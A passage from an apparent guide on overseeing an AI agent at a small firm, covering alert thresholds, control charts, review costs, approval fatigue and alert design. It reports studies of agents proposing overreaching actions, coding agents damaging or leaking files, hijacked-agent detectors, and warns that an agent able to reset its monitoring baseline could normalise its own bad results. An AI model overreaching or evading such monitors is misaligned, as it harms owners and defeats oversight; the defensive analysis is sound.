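A weekly total varies less in percentage terms than a daily one, because good and bad days partly cancel out. If days are independent, the weekly standard deviation is the daily 12% divided by the square root of 7, or 4.5%. A limit set 10% below the average weekly total is 2.2 standard deviations below it. About 1.4% of normal weeks fall below that limit, which gives 0.7 false alarms a year. After a real fall of 15%, the average week is 5 points below the limit, or 1.1 standard deviations, so the first weekly check catches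 the fall about 86% of the time.

| | Daily alert at 20% | Weekly alert at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | 17 | 0.7 |
| Real 15% fall caught in the first week | 94% | 86% |

The daily rule takes three days on average to trigger, while the weekly rule, which otherwise looks far better, can't trigger until the week is over. Each day of a 15% fall costs the firm about $1,700 in sales, so a warning four days earlier is worth up to $6,900 in revenue if the director can find and fix the cause at once. If each false alarm takes an hour of her time, and that hour is worth $100, the 17 false alarms cost $1,700 a year. With one real fall a year, the daily rule could pay for itself, although the firm would gain only the profit on those sales, not the full revenue.

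With the same number of false alarms, the weekly rule is clearly better at detecting a 15% fall. To match the weekly rule's 0.7 false alarms a year, the firm would have to raise the daily limit to almost 35%, and the daily rule would then catch the fall within a week only about 30% of the time.

### Seasons and correlated days

If the firm normally sells 25% less on Sundays than on an average day, and the daily rule compares every day with the same $11,400 baseline, about two Sundays in three trigger the rule, which adds more than 30 false alarms a year. The fixed baseline also makes the rule less sensitive on busy days. If Saturday sales are normally 25% above average, they can fall by 15% and still be above the baseline. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks solves both problems.

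A weekly total evens out differences between days of the week, but it still varies with the season. A shop that averages $110,000 a week in December and returns to $80,000 in January is 27% below its recent average, even though nothing is wrong. The firm could compare January with last January, adjusted for growth since then, but a single unusual week last year, such as one with a big promotion, would distort the comparison.

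Bad days also tend to come together, because a competitor's sale or a spell of hot weather lasts several days. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive days, 0.25 between days two apart, and so on. Good and bad days then cancel out less within a week, and the standard deviation of the weekly figure rises from 4.5% to 7.1%. The 10% rule now gives about four false alarms a year instead of 0.7, and catches the 15% fall at the first check only 76% of the time. The daily rule still triggers on 17 normal days a year, but those days come in clusters, and its chance of catching the fall within a week drops below 94%.

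The firm also has to estimate its standard deviation, and an estimate from 26 weeks of sales is typically off by about 14%. If the true weekly standard deviation is 5.2% instead of 4.5%, false alarms double to 1.4 a year. So the firm should also run the proposed rule over its sales records for the past year or two and count the alerts. That takes an afternoon, and the count includes the effects of seasons, correlated days and any departure from the bell curve.

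### A baseline that falls along with revenue

Many firms compare each week's figure with the average of the previous four weeks, because this baseline updates itself. But the baseline also falls during a slow decline. Suppose revenue falls by 3% every week, and an alert triggers when revenue is 10% below the baseline. In week 10, revenue is $59,000 and the baseline is $63,700, so revenue is 7.4% below it. The gap stays at 7.4% because the baseline shrinks at the same rate as revenue, so the alert never triggers. After 26 weeks, weekly revenue is $36,200, down 55%. Even a steady fall of 4% a week leaves revenue only 9.8% below the baseline.

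In practice, random variation would trigger some alerts despite this fault. With a weekly standard deviation of 4.5%, it would push the figure past the limit in nearly three weeks out of ten, so the managing director would probably get an alert in the first month or so. But the message would report a similar drop in week 20 as in week 4, such as "11% below baseline", and the next week's figure would often be back inside the limit. She could easily take it for an ordinary dip. A business with steadier sales, such as one selling subscriptions, might get no alert at all.

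Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, notes that when software learns by itself what is normal on a computer network, an attacker can gradually train it to treat his activity as normal. A pricing agent that loses a few customers every week shifts the kitchen firm's baseline in the same way, without anyone intending it.

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline. If the firm keeps comparing with $80,000, the 3% weekly decline triggers the 10% rule in the fourth week, when revenue is down 11.5%. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. If revenue has grown to $100,000 a week, a sudden fall to $75,000 is a 25% loss, but it doesn't trigger the rule because it is only 6% below the old baseline. Somebody therefore has to reset the baseline, perhaps every quarter, after checking that the new level is healthy. A person should make that decision, because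 an agent that could reset the baseline could make its own bad results normal.

### Control charts

Factories have worked on the same problem since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs developed the control chart to separate ordinary variation in a production process from variation with a cause worth looking for. The chart plots each measurement around a centre line, with limits usually three standard deviations above and below it. Staff investigate any point outside the limits.

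For the kitchen firm's weekly revenue, three standard deviations are 13.6%, so the lower limit is about $69,100. The week of $70,400 that set off Rule 3 was above that limit. Chance alone would produce a week that bad less than once in four years, so the director was right to look into it, but a factory using the standard limits would have carried on. A chart with these limits gives a false alarm on the low side about once in 14 years and catches the 15% fall in its first week 62% of the time. Three standard deviations is a convention, as 10% is, but it adapts to each quantity, so the firm can use the same chart for revenue, refunds and delivery times without choosing a separate percentage for each.

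A Shewhart chart judges each point separately. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this works well for large, abrupt changes but ignores recent points that could reveal small, lasting ones. Eight weeks in a row at 6% below baseline would never cross the limit, though few people who saw the eight figures together would call them normal.

### Adding up the shortfalls

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the shortfalls and triggers when the total gets too large. Written for falls in revenue, the formula is:

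S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + d(n) − k), with an alert when S(n) > H

Here d(n) is this week's shortfall as a percentage of the baseline, which is negative in a good week. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary small shortfalls from adding up. If the total drops below zero, it resets to zero so that good results in spring can't offset a bad summer. H is the limit on the total.

Bourazas advises setting k at half the size of the change that one wants to detect. To detect a lasting fall of 4.5%, one weekly standard deviation, the firm would use about 2.3 points. The choice of H determines how often false alarms occur. For k and H measured in standard deviations, Bourazas gives an approximation due to the statistician Siegmund for the average number of periods between false alarms:

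(e^b − b − 1) / (2k²), where b = 2k(H + 1.166)

With k = 0.5 and H = 3.5, b is 4.67 and there is one false alarm about every 200 weeks, or roughly every four years. That value of H is about 16 percentage points.

In the following eight weeks of invented figures, revenue is normal at first and then runs about 6% low from the fourth week:

| Week | Revenue | Shortfall d | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
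| 1 | $77,600 | 3% | 0.7 |
| 2 | $83,200 | −4% | 0 |
| 3 | $79,200 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | $74,400 | 7% | 4.7 |
| 5 | $76,800 | 4% | 6.4 |
| 6 | $73,600 | 8% | 12.1 |
| 7 | $78,400 | 2% | 11.8 |
| 8 | $72,800 | 9% | 18.5, alert |

No week is down by as much as 10%, so Rule 3 never triggers an alert. The CUSUM chart triggers one in week 8. The best estimate of when the change began is the week after the total was last zero, here week 4, so the director can look up what the agent changed that week. She can also estimate the size of the fall by dividing the total of 18.5 by the five weeks from week 4 to week 8 and adding back the allowance of 2.3, which gives 6%.

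The CUSUM chart takes about five weeks on average to detect a 6% fall. Rule 3 is nearly as quick, because random variation eventually pushes one week's fall past 10%, but it gives about three times as many false alarms. A plain weekly limit would have to be close to 12% to give as few false alarms as the CUSUM chart, and it would then take nine or ten weeks to detect the same fall.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the two kinds of chart for changes of different sizes. The numbers below are the average number of measurements until an alert, for a Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations and a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and H = 5, both watching for rises as well as falls:

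| Real change, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At the kitchen firm, the Shewhart chart would take 44 weeks to detect a lasting fall of 4.5%, and the CUSUM chart would take 10. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker to detect a fall of 14% or more, so many factories run both. The same chapter describes a compromise, the EWMA chart, which plots a weighted average of all the measurements and gives the latest one the most weight. In one setting that still gives 370 measurements between false alarms, as on the Shewhart chart, it takes 13 measurements to detect a change of one standard deviation and 2 to detect a change of three. An EWMA chart compares its moving average with a fixed centre line, so it avoids the fault of the four-week baseline.

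After an alert, the director might reverse the agent's price changes without being sure that they caused it. The chapter suggests restarting the total at half the limit instead of zero. If the problem continues, the chart detects a change of one standard deviation after 6 measurements instead of 10, while the average time between false alarms drops only from 465 measurements to 430.

CUSUM charts can also give false alarms when variation increases but the average hasn't changed. In Bourazas's example, doubling the standard deviation cuts the time between alerts from 200 measurements to about 15. Correlation between consecutive measurements also causes false alarms, and a correlation of 0.5 shortens the time between alerts from 200 measurements to 38. The usual remedy for correlation is to forecast each value from the ones before it and chart the forecast errors. This removes the false alarms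 but delays the warning of a real decline, because a forecast based on yesterday's revenue partly adapts to the decline. With a correlation of 0.5, the forecast absorbs half of a lasting 15% fall from the second day on, so the errors average only 7.5%.

### Why most alerts are about nothing

The rules for salaries and payments apply to single actions, so weekly noise doesn't affect them. But wrong actions are rare, so even a rule that classifies most actions correctly can produce mostly false alerts. For example, a larger company might make 1,000 pay changes a year, 5 of them wrong. If its rule flags 80% of the wrong changes and 5% of the correct ones, it will flag 4 wrong changes and about 50 correct ones. Only 4 of about 54 alerts would concern a real mistake, a precision of about 7%.

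In general, if π is the share of actions that are wrong:

precision = π × (share of wrong actions flagged) / [π × (share of wrong actions flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of correct actions flagged)]

Flagging fewer correct changes would raise the rule's precision more than catching more mistakes. If the rule caught all five mistakes, precision would rise to just 9%, but if it flagged 1% of the correct changes instead of 5%, precision would rise to 29%. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false.

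Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested software that checks the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control of it. One detector scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, so 7.6% of its alerts were correct. That percentage ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending only on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious.

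A firm can miss this problem if it tests a rule on cases that include a much larger share of errors than its real work does. On 50 wrong pay changes and 50 correct ones, the rule above would have a precision of 94%. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and none of the evaluations varied that share. A company where one action in 200 is wrong therefore can't learn much from a supplier's precision figure unless the supplier also gives the share of correct actions that the product flags.

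### When is a review worth its cost?

A rule with a precision of 7% can still be worth using. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for hackers, who are such a small share of users that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. Whether to act depends on the costs of a review and of a mistake. The general principle, given by Elkan (2001) in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, which is calculated by weighting the decision's cost in each situation by the probability of that situation.

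For an action that the gate can hold, this takes four quantities. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the cost of a review, and h the chance that the reviewer catches the harm. If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is pL. With a review, the firm pays c for certain and still suffers the loss if the action is harmful and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − h)L. The review is worth it when

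c + p(1 − h)L < pL, which simplifies to p > c/(hL)

If a review costs $20, a harmful action loses the firm $5,000 and the reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions, the cut-off is 20/(0.7 × 5,000), or about 0.6%. The firm should ask a person to review any action with a higher chance of harm than that.

Suppose a wrong pay change at the larger company also costs $5,000. Of the changes its rule flags, 7% are wrong, which is far above the cut-off, while the error rate among those it lets through is about 0.1%, well below it. So the rule is a sensible way to choose which changes to review, despite the 50 false alarms. The 54 reviews cost about $1,080 and prevent an expected $14,000 of losses. Reviewing all 1,000 changes would cost $20,000 and prevent an expected $17,500 of losses.

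The calculation leaves out some costs. Holding a legitimate payment can lead to a late fee or annoy a supplier, and a reviewer may reject a payment that was fine. The firm can add the average of these costs to c. More seriously, h isn't fixed, because reviewers catch less as the number of alerts grows. If h drops to 0.35, the cut-off doubles to 1.1%.

The cost rule also assumes that the finance manager can always do one more review for another $20. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes independent decisions from those where only a fixed number of candidates can be chosen. If 30 actions a week exceed the cut-off and she has time for 12, a threshold on p doesn't determine which 12 she should review. She should choose those with the largest p × L, assuming she is equally good at reviewing all of them and each takes the same time.

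The hardest number to find is p. A firm with years of records can sort past pay changes by size, work out what share of each group was wrong, and set the threshold at the size where that share rises above the cut-off. The kitchen firm makes perhaps 60 pay changes a year. Even if none of them was wrong, the true rate could be as high as 5%, so the firm can't tell from those records whether it is 0.1% or 1%. The firm could ask its payroll provider for figures from similar firms, or have the agent estimate p for each action if there was reason to trust the agent's estimates.

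A small firm can still use the formula backwards, to find the error rate at which its threshold is right. If a wrong payment means losing the whole amount, Rule 2's threshold of $5,000 is right when about one payment in 175 is wrong. If the finance manager thinks the rate is closer to one in 1,000, the threshold should be about $28,600, and if she thinks it is closer to one in 50, about $1,400. She may not know the rate, but she can probably say which of these three is closest.

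### Percentages and amounts

Rule 1 uses a percentage and Rule 2 an amount, because either limit alone can hold or pass the wrong changes. Under a 10% limit, the managing director's pay can rise from $180,000 to $196,000 without review, while a part-time packer's raise from $9,000 to $10,000 has to wait for approval. A limit of $5,000 a year would hold the director's raise for approval, but it would let through a change in the packer's pay from $9,000 to $13,900, which is probably a typing error.

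In the cost rule, the percentage change mostly helps estimate p, because a large relative change is unusual and more likely to be a mistake. The dollar amount helps estimate L. The decision depends on both, so the firm could hold any change that exceeds both 10% and $1,500 a year, as well as any change above $5,000. These thresholds let the packer's $1,000 raise through, stop the other two changes, and still hold the warehouse supervisor's $6,500 raise.

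The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, illustrates the difference with two examples. In the bank loan example, approving a bad customer costs on average five times as much as refusing a good one, so the same cut-off works for every customer. In the credit card fraud example, the cost depends on the amount of each transaction, so a 2% chance of fraud justifies a phone call for a $3,000 purchase but not for a $12 one.

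Percentage changes are also unreliable for small numbers. If the firm sells three copper pans in a normal week and two in the next, sales have fallen by a third, but if customers buy independently, the standard deviation of such a count is about 58% of its average. At 300 pans a week, it is about 6%. Rare events such as refunds therefore need a chart made for counts. Bourazas gives the allowance for such a CUSUM chart as the difference between the bad and normal rates, divided by the difference between their natural logarithms. To detect a rise from 4 refunds a week to 8, the firm would subtract an allowance of about 5.8 from each week's count and add up the results.

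### Actions that nobody can undo

L is the loss that remains after the firm has corrected the mistake, so it depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how soon somebody notices. The cut-off varies enormously as a result. With the same $20 review and the same 70% reviewer, and with invented losses:

| Action | Loss that remains | Review if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, corrected within the hour | $50 | 57% |
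| Wrong raise of $6,500 a year, corrected after one month | $540 | 5% |
| Payment to a fraudster's account | $5,000 | 0.6% |
| The same, for a larger invoice | $50,000 | 0.06% |

A person doesn't need to approve every price change if somebody will notice a wrong price within the hour. If nobody looks at the prices for a month, the loss is much larger and a review is easier to justify. The threshold should also be lower for payments to new accounts, because money sent there may be impossible to recover. A regular supplier who receives $3,000 too much will probably take the same overpayment off the next invoice.

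Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested unequal penalties for errors made by a gate that holds coding agents' actions for human review. Fixed rules score the risk of clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. The penalty was 1 point for holding a safe action, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run, such as an obfuscated command to delete files. On 125 test actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. Turan notes that this result depends on the chosen ratio of 50 to 1. The choice of test actions matters at least as much, because 83 of the 125 were dangerous by the study's own labels. In a business where five actions in 1,000 are wrong, the same penalties could lead to a very different policy.

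Expected cost also counts one loss of $50,000 the same as ten losses of $5,000, though a firm of forty people might survive the ten smaller losses but not the single large one. The kitchen firm should set a lower threshold than the formula gives, or use a hard limit, for payments that could ruin it.

Responses to an alert also vary in how reversible they are, and a response that does little harm when the alarm is false justifies a more sensitive threshold. The director loses only a few minutes reading a message about a normal week, so the firm could notify her whenever weekly revenue is 7% down, which under the original assumptions means about three false alarms a year. Freezing all price changes during a busy season would do much more harm. If the firm froze prices only after a 14% fall, chance alone would trigger a freeze about once in 19 years.

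## What do people do when the alert arrives?

The cost rule for reviews depends on h, the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action. The earlier examples used an invented value of 70% for h, but one of the few direct measurements is far lower. It comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which in manual mode (the usual default until August 2026) asks the user for permission before running commands or changing files.

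Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands an agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

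An automated check that Anthropic built to replace these requests blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the check the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A finance manager guarding her own firm's money may review requests more carefully, but the gap between 13.6% and 70% is large.

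With h at 13.6%, a $20 review of an action that could lose $5,000 is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 2.9%, instead of 0.6%. Reviews would still be worthwhile for the larger company from the earlier example, where 4 of 54 alerts concern a real mistake. It would spend $1,080 on them and prevent an expected $2,720 of losses. But the testers did worse in long sessions, refusing only about 5% of the dangerous commands that came after 50 or more requests. At that rate, the company's reviews would prevent an expected $1,000 of losses, $80 less than they cost.

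### Yan's experiment with three permission designs

Yan, whose permission system came up earlier, also tested how people without a software background supervise an agent. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of morning email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond anything the participant had asked for. Those 7 were to phone the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read recent bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

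One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing 8 and passing 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a question.

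| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After adjustment for the action and the order of events, people with their own rules blocked overreach 20.1 percentage points less often than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked it 14.5 points less often than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required actions through. The time saved by standing rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

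Few of the overreaching actions in the third group happened because a rule allowed them. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The groups differed mainly in how they answered the same questions. People who approved each action said yes to 40% of the overreaching requests, and people with their own rules said yes to 67% of those they saw. For reading private messages, the figures were 35% and 74%. Selection explains only a small part of this gap. Participants who had written "never" didn't get the question, but even with every "never" counted as a refusal, the assistant carried out 60% of all overreaching actions in the third group.

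Nobody knows why they approved more. People who have just written rules may feel already protected and treat each question as a formality, but Yan didn't test that. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since this group answered fewer requests than the group that did best. A late round of recruitment for the third group didn't create the result either. Without those extra people, the group has 16 members, and the gap between it and the group asked to approve each action is 25.0 points.

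The experiment also involved no real money or messages, and an overreaching action is not necessarily harmful. Somebody who approved the travel insurance may have wanted it. However, participants did contradict themselves. Before the day began, they had said what the assistant should do in example cases. The third group later received 56 requests for overreaching actions that the recipient had said should never happen, and approved 24.

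In Yan's terms, the kitchen firm's salary and payment rules are both "ask" rules. They set who will make the decision when a case comes up. Only a hard limit settles the decision in advance. Hard limits have a drawback too, because the participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. The firm can reduce this problem by making its limits narrow. A ban on all payments to new accounts would stop ordinary business, but a ban on paying more than $10,000 to an account added that week would rarely interfere with it.

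### Approval fatigue

The day in Yan's experiment was short. In daily use, people answer the same kind of request hundreds of times, and many stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. It matters for many current products, because 15 of the 21 agent systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) ask the user to approve actions as they come up.

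For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers recruited through contacts and social media, so practitioners are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

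More encouragingly, three quarters of respondents in the same survey look more closely when the agent asks to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. People pay more attention when they expect risk, which helps only if the request makes the risk visible.

Often the alert doesn't arrive. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or that had a flaw which could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions go through without a prompt, typically by switching on "YOLO mode". In 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the file contains. Some reports belong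 to both groups. The reports show ways that review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people seldom post about an approval that went well.

### Can more review make a firm less safe?

Turan used a simulation to argue that it can. The reviewer in it is a formula for reliability, the chance of judging an action correctly after ℓ reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

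C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews she can do without making mistakes. Her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, until she catches only 20% of dangerous actions. With a capacity of 25, she is 60% reliable at the 45th review and reaches the 20% minimum at the 65th.

Turan applied this to the 125 test actions described earlier, which a program had scored for risk. If the program sends the reviewer few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself, but if it sends nearly all of them, she tires and approves dangerous ones. With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions worked best but still let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was escalated.

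The result follows from the formula, because the optimum falls below full escalation whenever reviewers get bad enough under load. Turan assumed the curve for that decline and did not fit it to data on people. He also tested how far reviewers agree on what is risky, but his three reviewers were personas played by a language model. The cautious persona called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real colleagues may disagree more or less. Turan therefore made a plausible worry precise, but his percentages are not estimates for a finance department.

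Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on the shape of the curve. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 requests, but even their early rate was lower than the simulated reviewer's final rate. A firm with reviewers like that would gain little from sending them fewer requests unless it also changed what the requests looked like. The fall is uncertain evidence of tiredness, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

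### Hospitals, browsers and control rooms

For decades, hospital software has warned doctors about possible allergies and dangerous drug combinations when they prescribe, and doctors can override the warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the published studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

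An override may be the right decision. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that doctors had overridden 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts, and judged that 53% of the overrides they assessed were appropriate. That share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies, so most of the overridden allergy alerts were unnecessary, while most of the overridden kidney alerts should have been followed. The kitchen firm couldn't tell whether its finance manager was right to approve held payments just from how often she approved them. It would have to check a sample of her approvals against the records.

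The number of alerts also seems to matter. In a study of primary care by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), the likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. This evidence from real patients supports the kind of decline that Turan assumed, but visits with many reminders also involve sicker patients, whose doctors have other reasons to set a reminder aside.

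The evidence from web browsers is more hopeful, because people do heed some of the warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded over 25 million browser warnings in actual use. Chrome users continued past 70% of the warnings about insecure connections, and Firefox users continued past 33%. For warnings about malicious software, the rates were 23% in Chrome and 7% in Firefox. Wang and colleagues give a much higher figure for insecure connections, writing that users click through more than 90% of those warnings. How often people heed a warning depends heavily on its design and on how often it has been right.

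ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator over the long run, and about two as the most an operator can manage. It counts more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. Operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. A list of warnings can have the same effect as a flood, and a Citigroup trader overrode such a list in 2022 while placing a mistaken order.

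The finance manager has eight held actions a week, far below these limits. But the limits are for somebody whose whole job is to watch the plant, and the finance manager has other work. The standard's definition of an alarm is more useful to her firm than its numbers. An alarm must require a timely response from the operator, and a message that requires none belongs in a log. The weekly revenue alert therefore qualifies only if the managing director knows what to do when it arrives, such as checking the agent's price changes and then the stock of the ten best-selling products.

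### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Even a reviewer who isn't tired may defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of looking for evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. The finance manager may approve a payment just because the agent, which is usually right, proposed it. She may also overlook a strange payment of $4,800 on the bank statement because she has come to assume that all is well when no alert arrives.

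Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Telling the finance manager to be careful is therefore a weak safeguard, much like telling the agent to be careful.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, a task modelled on the work of radar operators. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling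 airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The reviewer's performance therefore depends on the threshold. If a rule has a precision of 7%, she wastes time on the 93% of alerts that are false and learns that alerts are nearly always false, which makes her more likely to miss a real one. The calculation of expected cost treated precision and h as independent, but a firm that improves precision will probably improve h as well.

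### What an alert should show

Zhong and colleagues trace uninformative prompts to a simple cause: they show the command, while the user needs to know its effect. For the kitchen firm's $7,400 payment, an alert that shows the effect might look like this:

```
HELD       Payment of $7,400 to the packaging supplier
RULE       Payments above $5,000 need approval
ORDER      The purchase order is for $4,700
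USUAL      Last six payments: $3,900 to $5,200
ACCOUNT    Bank details unchanged for three years
APPROVE    Money leaves at 16:00 and may be impossible to recover
REJECT     Invoice stays open, due in nine days
```

The third line shows the mistake. In the earlier version of this example, the finance manager had to look up the purchase order herself, which she might not do for the fifth alert of the afternoon. Code can fetch every line of the alert from the firm's records. If the agent wrote the alert instead, it could repeat its misreading of the order, and the reviewer would see no discrepancy.

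It is less clear that the alert should include the agent's reasons for the payment. They can point her to something she didn't know, such as a second delivery, but they can also persuade her of something false. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. It is safer to show the records first and the agent's account below them.

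Another method makes the reviewer think before she sees the proposal. For instance, she could enter the amount on the purchase order before seeing the agent's proposed payment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such methods and found that they reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did. People liked the most effective ones least, so a firm could keep those for the few payments large enough to justify the annoyance. A test of alerts that also show the agent's earlier actions is relevant mainly to harm that accumulates through permitted steps.

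The choice of answers also matters. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting a reviewer reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. "Reject and recheck the invoice" tells the agent to try again with the right amount, while "reject and stop paying this supplier" tells it not to try again. If the reviewer can only say "no", the agent has to guess which was meant. They also warn against treating a run of approvals as a lasting preference, because the reviewer may just be tired. Many tools offer an "always allow" button when users are most tired of being asked.

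### What happens if nobody answers?

In the company-wide design described earlier, silence never counts as consent, so a held payment waits or ends while the finance manager is on a plane. Letting it through can be cheaper if delay costs more than the risk. With p and L as before, and d as the cost of holding up a legitimate action, letting it through costs pL on average and holding it costs (1 − p)d. Silence should count as consent only if

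pL < (1 − p)d

For example, rent might be $6,000 with a late fee of $150. If one such payment in 1,000 is wrong and the money is then lost, letting it through costs $6 on average and holding it costs about $150. For a payment of the same size to a new account, with a 5% chance of fraud, letting it through costs $300 on average and holding it costs about $143, so the gate should keep holding it. The formula depends on a good estimate of p, but the firm can avoid the choice in most cases by naming a deputy. If the finance manager hasn't answered within four hours, the alert goes to the managing director.

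For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown. The action goes ahead when the time is up, but the user can cancel it before then or undo it afterwards. A price change on a pan, for example, could have a fifteen-minute countdown. This removes most of the clicking, but the protection depends on somebody watching during those minutes, so at night actions go ahead without review.

An alert can also go unanswered because it never arrived. A spam filter may catch it, or it may go to the address of someone who no longer works there. The director wouldn't notice, because she gets no alerts in a good week either. A test alert every Monday that she has to acknowledge would reveal the fault within a week.

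### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act turns some of this into law for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, although psychological evidence suggests that awareness alone does little. Under Article 26, the employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits the number of alerts one person may receive or sets the share of errors she must catch.

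Pay decisions probably fall under these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work relationships, promotion or dismissal. It doesn't mention pay separately, but a salary is a term of employment on any ordinary reading, so an agent that decides who gets a raise would count as high-risk. An agent that only enters raises a manager has already signed may fall under an exception for narrow procedural tasks, provided it doesn't build profiles of people. Paying suppliers and pricing pans are not on the list. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for uses on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

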